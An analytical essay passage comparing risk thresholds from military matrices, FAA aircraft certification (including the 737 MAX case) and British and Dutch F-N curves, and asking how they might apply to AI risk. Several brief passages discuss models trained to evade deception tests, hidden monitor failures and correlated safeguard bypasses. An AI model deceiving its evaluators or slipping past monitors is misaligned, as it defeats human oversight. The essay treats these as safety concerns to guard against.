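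When an accident could kill tens to thousands of people, assessors add more severe bands to the ordinary risk matrix and demand much longer studies and several layers of protection. The essay places human extinction from AI on such a matrix, with a likelihood of 5 to 10 percent, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts. That is about four orders of magnitude above the limit set by the physicist Arthur Compton, who resolved to leave the Manhattan Project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. The essay argues that a mature industry would halt operations at once if it faced a risk in that part of the matrix.

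The survey figure is a weak input because it records opinions about a whole field over an unstated period, whereas a refinery's matrix holds yearly risks from particular equipment. The author concedes most of this. But the argument doesn't need a precise figure, because even one 1,000 times lower would be more than 15 times Compton's limit. The author's own proposals, an international ban on superintelligence and a massive investment in alignment research, would together reduce the risk by two or three orders of magnitude, which would still leave it above that limit. The argument won't persuade anyone who considers extinction practically impossible, because a matrix can't settle whether the scenario is credible at all.

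The example also shows the limit of the military classes. Under 882E, a 5 percent chance of human extinction and a 5 percent chance that one mechanic dies would both score 1B, a high risk. This matters little for individual weapons, because few of their hazards could kill more than a crew or a crowd. An AI rule meant to distinguish between such outcomes would need to add bands above "catastrophic" to the four military classes.

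Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, such as a flat tyre on the road, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the boot. The military process depends heavily on evident failures, because mishap reports correct wrong scores after equipment enters service. The essay warns that training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive without detection, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. A low score based on those tests would then be least reliable for the most dangerous models.

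The author knew of no major AI company that had published an estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards. Military programmes don't usually publish theirs either, but an identifiable official has to accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it, and the government keeps the supporting documents for the life of the system.

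## The view that each class of outcome needs a maximum probability: aircraft certification

For a new airliner, aircraft regulators set a maximum probability for each severity class, and a manufacturer whose design exceeds a maximum normally has to change the design. This is stricter than the US military's approach, which lets an official who is senior enough accept a high risk.

The case for a fixed maximum is that it settles how much risk is acceptable before anyone knows what a particular fix will cost. Passengers can't inspect a hydraulic system, and a manufacturer with orders to fill is a poor judge of how much risk passengers should bear. A maximum also gives engineers a design target, so if losing hydraulic pressure would bring down the aircraft, they know from the start that a single pump isn't enough.

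In the US, the limits come from section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers the systems on large aircraft. The regulation states the limit for each class in words such as "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces it, gives the corresponding numbers in an advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The circular isn't legally binding, so a manufacturer can propose another way of showing that its design is safe.

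### The five classes

The FAA classifies "failure conditions", which are the effects that one or more failures have on the aircraft and the people in or near it. For example, the loss of all hydraulic pressure is a failure condition, whatever combination of pump failures or other faults caused it.

| Class | Aircraft | Passengers and others | Flight crew | Maximum average probability per flight hour |
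|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | No effect on safety or operation | Inconvenience | No effect on workload | No limit |
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety margins or capabilities | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant reduction | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large reduction | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | Distress or overload, so that the crew may not do their tasks properly | About 1 in 10 million |
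| Catastrophic | Normally loss of the aircraft | Multiple fatalities | Death or incapacitation | About 1 in a billion |

From "minor" upwards, each step in severity cuts the allowed probability by a factor of 100. The limits are approximate because failure data are imprecise, so a calculated figure of three in a billion can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion.

"Multiple fatalities" means two or more, so a failure that would kill two passengers falls in the same class as one that would kill 400. The top military class similarly covers any number of deaths from one up.

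The "hazardous" class entered the US regulation only in 2024, although European regulators were already using it in the 1980s. Its definition includes fatal injuries to "a relatively small number" of people other than the flight crew. Since two deaths are already catastrophic, that number can only be one. Canada's regulator argued during the consultation that any death should count as catastrophic. The FAA declined in its final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), because the change would depart from industry practice, the agency's own past findings and the European definition. Those are reasons for keeping definitions aligned, but they don't explain why a fault that could kill one passenger may be 100 times as frequent as one that could kill two.

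### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. An appendix to the FAA circular sets out how British regulators arrived at it:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that a tenth of those accidents resulted from the design of aircraft systems. Severe accidents of this kind should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours.
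3. They found it impractical to analyse every hazard and check that the total stayed below that rate. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. One in 10 million divided by 100 is one in a billion.

Concorde's standard set no maximum probability for an individual catastrophic condition. The British added one later, when they wrote their general airworthiness requirements. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values since.

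The derivation is rough. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, would reach three times the original target without breaking any individual limit. But critics can see which step to dispute, which they can't do with California's threshold of 50 people. The derivation also starts from a record of real crashes.

The FAA states that its probability values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies for 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. A single condition at the limit would be expected to occur 0.06 times in the life of the fleet, which fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable" as something not anticipated to happen to any aircraft of the type. A hundred such conditions would together be expected to occur six times. The FAA credits the safety record to the combination of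 numbers, engineering judgment and designs that can tolerate failures.

### What a calculation can show

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can confirm the figure by flying an aircraft until it fails. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of components, which they can observe.

Suppose an aircraft needs at least one of its two pumps to work, an average flight lasts two hours, and the crew checks both pumps before takeoff. Each pump fails about once in 100,000 hours, so the chance that a given pump fails during a flight is 2 in 100,000. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both fail is that number squared, or 0.4 in a billion. Dividing by the two hours gives 0.2 in a billion per flight hour, which is well below the limit. If one leak could disable both pumps, their failures are not independent and this calculation understates the risk.

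The FAA does not accept a calculated probability as sufficient on its own. If experience indicates that a catastrophic condition can happen, the design is unacceptable even if the calculated probability is below one in a billion. Manufacturers must justify their data and assumptions, and where they can't validate an assumption that matters, they must either build in extra caution or show that the conclusion holds anyway. The FAA also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics. But for a simple, conventional system with a good service record, engineering judgment may be enough without any calculation.

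### Single failures and hidden failures

The FAA assumes that any single part may fail on any flight and requires that no such failure be catastrophic, even if the manufacturer shows that the part breaks only once in 10 billion hours. This requirement protects passengers from errors in calculated failure rates, because a backup still works when the estimate for a part is a thousand times too low.

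A "single failure" includes any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent. If two flight computers share a power supply, the failure of both may therefore count as a single failure. The only general exception is for failures so implausible that any knowledgeable, experienced person would dismiss them, and the manufacturer may not use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies.

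Manufacturers and regulators don't all agree with this principle. In 2024, the FAA applied it in a new rule on how system failures affect an aircraft's structure. Airbus, Bombardier and Canada's regulator had wanted the rule to leave out single failures that a manufacturer could show to be extremely improbable. Boeing supported including them, and the FAA did.

The 2024 rule also added a limit on hidden failures, such as a backup valve that has jammed without anyone noticing. The aircraft may then fly for months with only one working valve to prevent a crash. The FAA added the limit because such failures had contributed to past accidents and incidents, and the old regulations allowed it to certify designs vulnerable to them.

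The FAA circular has a worked example with two parts whose combined failure would be catastrophic:

- The hidden part fails 4 times per million hours, and its condition may go unchecked for 1,000 hours. The chance that it has already failed can therefore reach 4 in 1,000.
- The other part, whose failure would be noticed, fails once per 10 million hours. Its chance of failing during a 2.5-hour flight is 0.25 in a million.

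Multiplying the two gives one in a billion per flight, or 0.4 in a billion per flight hour. This meets the overall limit, but the design still fails because the chance that a hidden failure is present may not exceed 1 in 1,000. Checking the hidden part every 250 hours would reduce that chance to exactly 1 in 1,000.

The other part has a matching limit. Engineers must assume that the hidden failure has already happened and show that the remaining risk is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. Another pair of parts in the example fails this test, even though its overall probability is half that of the first pair. Before relying on either limit, the manufacturer must show that removing the problem, for instance by adding a sensor that reports the fault, is impractical.

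An AI developer might face a similar problem if its monitoring system stopped flagging dangerous requests. A limit on hidden failures would require the developer to test the monitor at fixed intervals, even if the developer estimated that the overall risk was low.

### Software

A program with an error in it will repeat that error whenever the same conditions arise. It doesn't wear out like a pump, so a failure rate per hour has little meaning. Engineers also can't test every state of a complex program. The FAA therefore accepts "development assurance", which means planned work to find and correct errors in a system's requirements, design and code. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous that work must be.

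For software, the FAA recognises DO-178, an industry standard with five levels. The levels differ in many ways, including how thoroughly tests must exercise the code.

| Worst failure condition | Software level | How far tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | Each condition in a decision must independently change the result |
| Hazardous | B | Each decision must go every possible way |
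| Major | C | Each statement must run |
| Minor | D | No such requirement |
| No safety effect | E | The standard's requirements do not apply |

Suppose a program lowers the landing gear if the aircraft is slow and the pilot has pulled a lever. At level C, the testers only have to make the program run the command. At level B, they must also try a case in which the gear stays up. At level A, they must show that changing either the speed or the lever alone can change the result.

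The level reflects the amount of care taken with the software. Nobody calculates a probability to choose it, and reaching level A doesn't entitle a manufacturer to claim that its software fails only once in a billion hours. The military treats software similarly, but its standard also accounts for how much control the software has.

It would be easy to match effort to severity in AI, but not to apply these tests, because one short prompt can run nearly every line of a language model's code while using only a tiny fraction of its abilities.

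### How Boeing classified the 737 MAX failure

The severity class determines the probability limit, the software level and whether a single failure is tolerable, so a mistake in choosing it affects all three. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of such a mistake.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with their trim switches but the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

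The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another false reading led to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which killed 157.

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate when it shouldn't, and classified this as "major" in normal flight, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB. The rules allow a major condition to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. The ban on catastrophic single failures doesn't apply to major conditions, so relying on one sensor did not automatically disqualify the design.

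The classification depended on what Boeing assumed pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and would act immediately to relieve the force on the controls. If the stabilizer kept moving, Boeing assumed they would follow a memorised procedure and switch off its electric motor. An MCAS fault would briefly add to the crew's workload if all these assumptions held, but could destroy the aircraft if they didn't.

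Boeing tested its assumptions in a simulator, but it simulated only the movement of the stabilizer, without simulating a specific cause. A real sensor fault also shook the captain's control column and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator therefore faced a much clearer problem than the pilots in the accidents. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016 and assessed the hazard in a simulator again, but left the classification unchanged.

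The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, but that crew landed safely. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew which switches to use, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The severity of the failure therefore seems to have depended partly on whether that pilot was there.

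The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. On all three flights, the crews did not react as Boeing had assumed. But Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, which told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to reduce the forces on the controls. The NTSB therefore addressed all seven of its recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to have manufacturers of other large aircraft check their assessments for the same weakness, and to develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots.

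The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher, blaming faulty technical assumptions, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". It also listed production pressure and a culture of concealment among the main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in under five months, the regulatory system was flawed.

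The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The NTSB had reached the finding about pilots a year earlier, so that finding doesn't depend on the dispute.

The FAA now tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and have a reasonable chance of responding in time. Manufacturers should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what would happen if the crew responded late or not at all. If the warning is recognisable and the workload isn't excessive, they may still assume the crew will respond correctly.

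AI developers may make the same assumption. A company could put a misbehaving agent in a lower severity class by assuming that a human supervisor would notice and stop it. To support that classification, it would need to test whether supervisors do this under realistic conditions, with many agents running and several alarms going off at once.

### The case for similar limits on AI

Behrens and Özcan argue for government limits on AI risk in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, written for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. They compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and find that in all four industries governments decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that they stay within that limit. US nuclear operators, for example, must keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the risk of a large radioactive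 release below one in a million. AI developers mostly choose their own limits, which Behrens and Özcan call an inversion of good practice elsewhere.

Their survey of AI policies dates from late 2024, before California, New York and Illinois passed their laws. But the inversion largely remains under those laws, since California still leaves developers to set their own thresholds.

Behrens and Özcan don't propose a numerical limit for AI. They regard acceptable risk as a judgment about trade-offs that policymakers should make in consultation with the people affected. They also note that several industries adopted limits only after a disaster, and they want AI to have limits beforehand. This is the strongest part of their case, because waiting for an accident record is dangerous if the first accident could be a catastrophe.

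The 737 MAX is cited as evidence that regulations also need independent oversight. They do, but an inspector who applied the FAA's guidance faithfully could still have accepted Boeing's assumptions about pilots. AI regulators would need to examine the assumptions behind a severity class as well as check whether a company had followed the procedure.

Another argument for strict limits, like the refinery comparison, is that engineers accept very little risk even when much less is at stake. US highway bridges, for example, have a design target equivalent to about a 1 in 4,000 chance of failure over 75 years. In 1978, engineers learned that a storm of a strength expected about every 16 years could topple the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper, and they had it urgently reinforced. They treated a yearly risk of about 1 in 16 to one tower and its surroundings as intolerable, so a similar risk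 to everyone should be intolerable too.

### Why the aircraft number does not transfer directly

The aircraft limit is a probability per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition, not for the whole aircraft. It's unclear what the equivalent of a flight hour would be for AI. Suppose a developer runs a million copies of an agent continuously for a year, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance per hour of causing a catastrophe. Together they run for 8.76 billion hours, so the expected number of catastrophes is almost nine. A limit for AI would have to apply to everything a developer runs, or become stricter as the number of copies grows.

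The evidence behind the number is harder to replace. The FAA wants failure rates measured after a component's early defects have appeared and before it wears out, and prefers records from similar parts in similar conditions. Aircraft makers have those records because they reuse pumps, valves and sensors for decades. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new model can fail in ways its predecessor couldn't.

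A further difficulty is that AI safeguards may not fail independently. Suppose a developer protects a model with three safeguards, each of which misses one dangerous request in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three will miss the same request one time in a billion. But the safeguards may have been trained on similar data, and a trick that gets past one may get past the others. If the other two both fail in a tenth of the cases where the first does, all three will miss one request in 10,000, which is 100,000 times as often. Under the FAA's definition, safeguards that a developer can't show to be independent would count as a single safeguard.

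Deliberate misuse makes the calculation even harder because, unlike a failing pump, a person can search for weaknesses in the safeguards. Someone trying to build a weapon will keep rewording a request until something works. The FAA excludes sabotage from the outside events that manufacturers consider in this analysis, and intends its numbers only for hazards that are "statistically controllable". Help with weapons would therefore fall outside this method, as it does under the military standard.

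When the FAA can't define a meaningful probability, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. It exempts some emergency evacuation equipment from the probability limits, for example, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. An AI regulator could likewise apply the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures without setting a probability, by requiring at least two safeguards against each catastrophic outcome and having testers try the attacks that defeat one safeguard on the other.

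## The view that larger death tolls must be rarer: F-N curves in Britain and the Netherlands

A single class for all accidents with multiple deaths works fairly well in aviation, because an aircraft holds a limited number of people. But a leak from a chlorine tank beside a town could kill nobody, five people or several hundred, depending on the size of the leak and the direction of the wind. A regulator with one class for "catastrophic" accidents would treat the last two outcomes alike.

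British and Dutch regulators of chemical sites therefore used a sloping line instead. The line sets a maximum frequency for each death toll, and the maximum falls as the toll rises. The argument for it is that people will put up with small accidents nearby more often than disasters, and regulators can use the line to specify exactly how much more often. They don't have to decide how many deaths make a harm catastrophic rather than serious.

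The line limits societal risk, the risk that one event kills many people. Regulators separately limit individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies. The same individual risk can come with very different societal risks. If a plant gives its nearest neighbour a one in a million chance of death each year, that figure is the same whether the neighbour lives alone or in a tower block with 500 others, but a single accident could kill 500 people only if the tower block is there.

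### Building an F-N curve

Suppose a chemical works stores liquefied gas near a housing estate, and its engineers identify four accidents that could kill neighbours. The frequencies are invented and given per million years to avoid long decimals.

| Accident | Deaths (N) | Frequency of this accident | Frequency of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 2 | 2,000 | 2,260 |
| Tank fire | 10 | 200 | 260 |
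| Burst pipe and gas cloud | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Rupture of the whole tank | 200 | 10 | 10 |

To get the last column, the engineers start with the worst accident and add the others one at a time. Only the rupture can kill 200 people, so F is 10 when N is 200. Both the rupture and the gas cloud can kill at least 60, so F is 10 plus 50 when N is 60. Plotting F against N gives the F-N curve, which descends to the right in steps. Both axes usually rise in factors of ten so that small and large accidents fit on one graph.

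Because the F-N curve adds the frequencies together, engineers also can't make an accident look rarer by splitting it into separate cases. If they compared each accident with the limit separately, they could split the gas cloud into "gas cloud in a west wind" and "gas cloud in an east wind", and each would look half as frequent.

### What the slope means

A regulator sets a limit by drawing a criterion line on the same graph. The usual formula is F = C/N^a, where C is the highest yearly frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person, and a determines how fast the allowed frequency falls as the death toll grows. On logarithmic axes, the line is straight with slope -a.

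If a is 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. A single accident on the line then contributes the same number of expected deaths whatever its size, since N multiplied by C/N is always C. If a is 2, an accident ten times as deadly must be a hundred times as rare. A regulator who sets a above 1 would rather have ten accidents with ten deaths each than one accident with a hundred, although the total is the same. Specialists call this preference scale aversion.

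The idea came from nuclear power. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors against a line on a graph that showed how often a radioactive release of a given size could be allowed to happen. Chemical regulators later replaced release size with deaths on the horizontal axis.

### Britain's single point

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, published its criterion in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001). HSE considers a single accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. The criterion covers one "major industrial activity", such as everything a company runs on one site, a cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

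The number comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where refineries and gas stores stood close to thousands of homes. HSE investigated the risk there in the late 1970s. Parliament discussed its reports, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. A government advisory committee later endorsed the same limit for the transport of dangerous substances.

The British limit is therefore based on what politicians accepted at one place, where closing the plants would have been expensive. That is still a better basis than the one for California's threshold of more than 50 casualties. HSE also pairs its figure of 50 with a maximum frequency, which California does not do.

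HSE considered its one in 5,000 figure directly applicable only to major industrial installations, and warned that it might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Applying the figure to AI would extend it much further than applying it to dams or stadiums.

### ALARP, the duty below the limit

Even when a risk is below the limit, British law requires employers to reduce it "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE divides risks into three regions. Above the limit, a risk is intolerable whatever its benefits. In the lowest region, it is broadly acceptable and needs little beyond good practice. In the middle region, it is tolerable only if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it. "Tolerable" means that society will live with the risk in return for a benefit, even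 if not everyone is content with it.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular since withdrawn, explained how inspectors should apply this test to chemical sites under the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations. Operators had to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates were. They then had to answer "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" They could reject a measure because of its cost only if that cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

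Suppose the chemical works could fit a remote shut-off valve that halved the frequency of the gas cloud and the tank rupture. Those two accidents account for 5,000 expected deaths per million years (50 times 60, plus 10 times 200), so the valve would prevent 2,500, or 0.0025 a year and 0.05 over 20 years. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit would be roughly £82,500, excluding injuries and property damage.

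An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a valve that cost £200,000. Under ALARP the operator may still have to buy it, because the operator can refuse only if the cost exceeds the benefit by a certain multiple, which grows as the risk approaches the intolerable limit. HSE mentioned ten as a suggested upper value for the multiple but said it was "still unclear" how the multiple should change with risk. At a multiple of ten, the operator would have to pay up to £825,000 for the valve.

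ALARP makes the exact position of the limit less important, because a site just below it still has to look for improvements, whereas an aircraft maker whose calculated probability is below the maximum has largely met the numerical part of its test. But ALARP relies heavily on judgment. Two inspectors can disagree about what counts as gross disproportion, and an operator who leaves a possible measure off the list never has to explain why it wasn't adopted.

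### What HSE found when it applied the limit

HSE used information from operators' safety reports to estimate societal risk around all of Britain's major-hazard sites. About 50 of roughly 1,400 sites exceeded the criterion, according to a paper by an HSE official (O'Donnell 2009, *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*).

If each of those 50 sites has more than a one in 5,000 chance per year of a 50-death accident, together they should have more than one such accident per century. The true rate may be lower, since regulators' estimates tend to err on the side of caution. The limit applies to each site separately, so the total risk it allows depends on the number of sites. If all 1,400 sites were exactly at the limit, Britain could expect a 50-death accident about every three and a half years.

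HSE did not close the 50 sites. The government had already held a public consultation on societal risk in 2007, and HSE then tested methods in three local authority areas containing seven major-hazard sites. One problem was that HSE's advice on a proposed development counted the people who would live or work there, but not those already living around the major-hazard site. A council could therefore approve a series of small estates, each acceptable by itself, that together raised the possible death toll.

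By the time of the withdrawn circular, HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. It expected operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily and larger ones when old plant needed replacing. The circular also labelled the top region of societal risk "uncomfortably high" instead of "intolerable". In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), who work for a risk consultancy, say that the new label probably reflects the enforcement policy and that industry treats the two terms as equivalent.

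### Who turned the point into a line

The 2001 document gives the British criterion only at 50 deaths, and refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend it to other death tolls. In the later circular, HSE staff extended it by assuming that the point lay on a line with a slope of -1, an assumption that HSE's Risk Assessment Policy Unit confirmed. Since 50 times one in 5,000 is 0.01, the line is F = 0.01/N, which is how many accounts state the criterion. The staff put the boundary of the broadly acceptable region 100 times lower, at F = 0.0001/N.

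Stanley and colleagues date the circular to 2012 and trace its approach to a 1998 study by David Ball and Peter Floyd. They note that none of these criteria is set in law. The line has nevertheless spread, and Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), in its consultation draft *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice* (2026), describes the British point as an internationally accepted anchor for a line of slope -1.

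The invented chemical works passes this test. For accidents that kill 60 or more people, for example, the line is at 167 per million years, and the works' expected rate is 60 per million years. The works' risk is well above the broadly acceptable line, so the operator would still have to show that it is ALARP.

Companies often apply the line incorrectly. It limits all of a site's accidents combined, but many safety studies examine one accident at a time. Stanley and colleagues recommend making the limit ten times stricter for a single accident, assuming that a site may have about ten of similar size. British regulators divided up the target for Concorde in much the same way. The consultants found that targets for similar sites sometimes differed by orders of magnitude without clear justification.

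An industry forum has been writing a common guideline with HSE since 2021. Neilson and Nicholls's presentation on the project, *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, explains that operators would compare a site's whole F-N curve with HSE's criteria. It adds that the 2001 document, often mistaken for guidance for industry, describes how HSE regulates. The guideline was still out for consultation when Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming* reported that the forum expected to publish it later in 2026.

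### The Dutch value and its replacement

The Dutch line is much stricter. For a fixed installation, its usual formula is F = 0.001/N^2, starting at ten deaths. An accident that kills ten or more people should happen less than once in 100,000 years. For 100 or more deaths, the figure is 10 million years, and for 1,000 or more, it is a billion years.

The chemical works that passed the British test would fail the Dutch one at every step. It exceeds the Dutch value by a factor of 26 at ten deaths and 400 at 200 deaths.

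But the Dutch value was an "orientation value" rather than a hard legal limit, and municipalities had some freedom in how they dealt with it, as Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020) explains in a briefing for local officials. The binding rule, on individual risk, was that no home or large office could stand where a person who was always present and unprotected would have more than a one in a million chance of death per year. An authority could therefore approve a housing project that exceeded the group-risk value, provided that the homes met the individual-risk limit.

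The Dutch Environment and Planning Act, which took effect in January 2024, removed the requirement to calculate an F-N curve. Authorities must still take into account the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, according to *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*. They can do so by using "attention areas", asking the applicant to calculate the group risk, or calculating it themselves.

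An attention area is a mapped zone where an accident could kill people even indoors. There are separate areas for fire, explosion and toxic gas. In the 2020 plans, a fire area covered places where heat radiation could exceed 10 kilowatts per square metre, and a toxic cloud area extended at most 1.5 kilometres from the source. If a council designates part of a fire or explosion area for extra building rules, new buildings there need additional protection. The extra rules apply automatically to hospitals, primary schools and other buildings whose occupants can't easily escape.

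The government made the change because the curve had not worked well for making decisions. According to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving, an evaluation found that the curve's concepts and presentation did not fit how officials and citizens thought about risk. Planners also tended to calculate it only when a design was nearly finished and hard to change.

Another defect is that some measures save lives without changing the calculated group risk, according to the explanatory note to a draft decree, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (2026). Turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the hazard, or giving fire engines better access, does not move the curve. The infrastructure and water ministry now proposes to add toxic cloud areas along the main transport routes for dangerous goods.

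Dutch officials have not entirely abandoned the old value. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels* shows that the province, which includes Rotterdam, is writing an orientation value into its own policy rules for use under the Act. In *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*, den Breejen (2025) reports that authorities often still consider the level of group risk when they decide on extra building measures, and questions whether this makes sense.

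The Dutch experience is a reason to doubt that a similar curve would help AI regulators. Dutch officials had decades of data on tanks and pipelines, and standard software for the calculations, yet many found the result too abstract to guide a decision. A map of who could die and what would protect them requires far less precision about probability, but it gives no figure at which a risk becomes too high.

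### Why the two lines are so far apart

At 50 deaths, the British line allows 2 accidents in 10,000 years and the Dutch value allows 4 in 10 million years, so the British figure is 500 times higher. The different starting points account for a factor of 10, since C is 0.01 in Britain and 0.001 in the Netherlands. The slopes account for the remaining factor of 50, because the Dutch formula divides by N a second time.

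The two figures also serve different purposes. The British line is the limit of what a regulator will tolerate, and the ALARP duty applies below it. The Dutch value is closer to a target, so it may be fairer to compare it with Britain's broadly acceptable line. The two are equal at ten deaths, but at 50 deaths the broadly acceptable line is five times higher, and the ratio keeps growing with the death toll.

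Cost explains some of the remaining difference. Ministers set the British point for plants that already existed. HSE is stricter about new housing, because refusing permission for houses costs little compared with rebuilding a refinery. It generally advises against significant housing developments where a resident's individual risk would exceed 10 in a million per year, while its limit for the public near existing plants is 100 in a million.

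Other places have chosen other combinations. In a 2003 overview of risk measures, the Dutch engineers Bas Jonkman, Pieter van Gelder and Han Vrijling compared four official lines, which give the following limits.

| Place | Line | 10 or more deaths | 50 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.01/N | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hong Kong | 0.001/N | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1 million |
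| Denmark | 0.01/N^2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Netherlands | 0.001/N^2 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 1 billion |

The highest and lowest limits differ by a factor of 100 at ten deaths and 10,000 at 1,000 deaths. All four governments were regulating familiar technologies, and the Dutch are unlikely to value a life thousands of times more than the British do. The spread suggests that the seemingly technical choice of slope matters more than anything else once accidents become large.

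Evidence about public attitudes gives little support to a steep slope. O'Donnell reports that a literature review for HSE found little sign that people object to a large death toll as such. People react more strongly to some accidents because they dread the kind of death involved, because they take the accident as a sign that worse may follow, or because a company or government is to blame. A second study for HSE found some qualitative support for considering scale aversion in decisions overall, but concluded on balance that the numerical estimate of risk should not include it.

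Another argument for a steep slope doesn't depend on attitudes. A very large accident can fill every hospital in a region and leave nobody to run the water supply, so the thousandth death may bring more additional harm than the tenth. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving describes group risk as a measure of this kind of social disruption. The argument is plausible, but it would justify an exponent of 1.2 as well as it would justify 2.

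Dread, blame and the fear that worse will follow could also all be strong after a disaster involving an AI system, even one with a modest death toll. A line based only on the number of deaths would not account for them.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

In 1997, Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in the journal *Risk Analysis* that criterion lines are the wrong tool for judging whether a risk is tolerable. A site fails if its curve crosses the line anywhere, even if the curve is far below the line everywhere else. They argued that this rule leads to inconsistent decisions.

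A regulator applying the British line can reject a site that would kill fewer people than one it accepts. For example, suppose a site has only one possible accident, which would kill 50 people and happens 250 times per million years. The limit for 50 deaths is 200 times, so the site fails, with 12,500 expected deaths per million years. A second site has many possible accidents, and its curve runs just below the line from one death to 1,000. It passes, with almost 75,000 expected deaths over the same period, about six times as many as the first site.

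Uncertainty can produce an even stranger result. Suppose a company will build one of two designs:

- Design X has an accident that kills 10 people 1,500 times per million years. The limit is 1,000, so it fails.
- Design Y has an accident that kills 100 people 150 times per million years. The limit is 100, so it fails too.

If the company chooses between the designs by tossing a coin, each accident becomes half as likely. The frequency of ten or more deaths is 750 plus 75, or 825, and the frequency of 100 deaths is 75. Both are below the limit, so the project passes. Yet the regulator knows it will have approved a design it considers intolerable, whichever way the coin lands.

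This problem would matter for AI, where uncertainty about how a system behaves is normal. A developer that didn't know which of two dangerous abilities its model had could pass by averaging over the two possibilities. Running tests to find out would then make it fail, so the line would give it a reason not to test.

Evans and Verlander preferred to score every possible outcome by how bad it is, multiply each score by the outcome's probability and add up the results. A regulator who dislikes large accidents can give them scores that rise faster than the number of deaths. The total reflects the whole curve instead of only its worst point, and neither paradox can arise.

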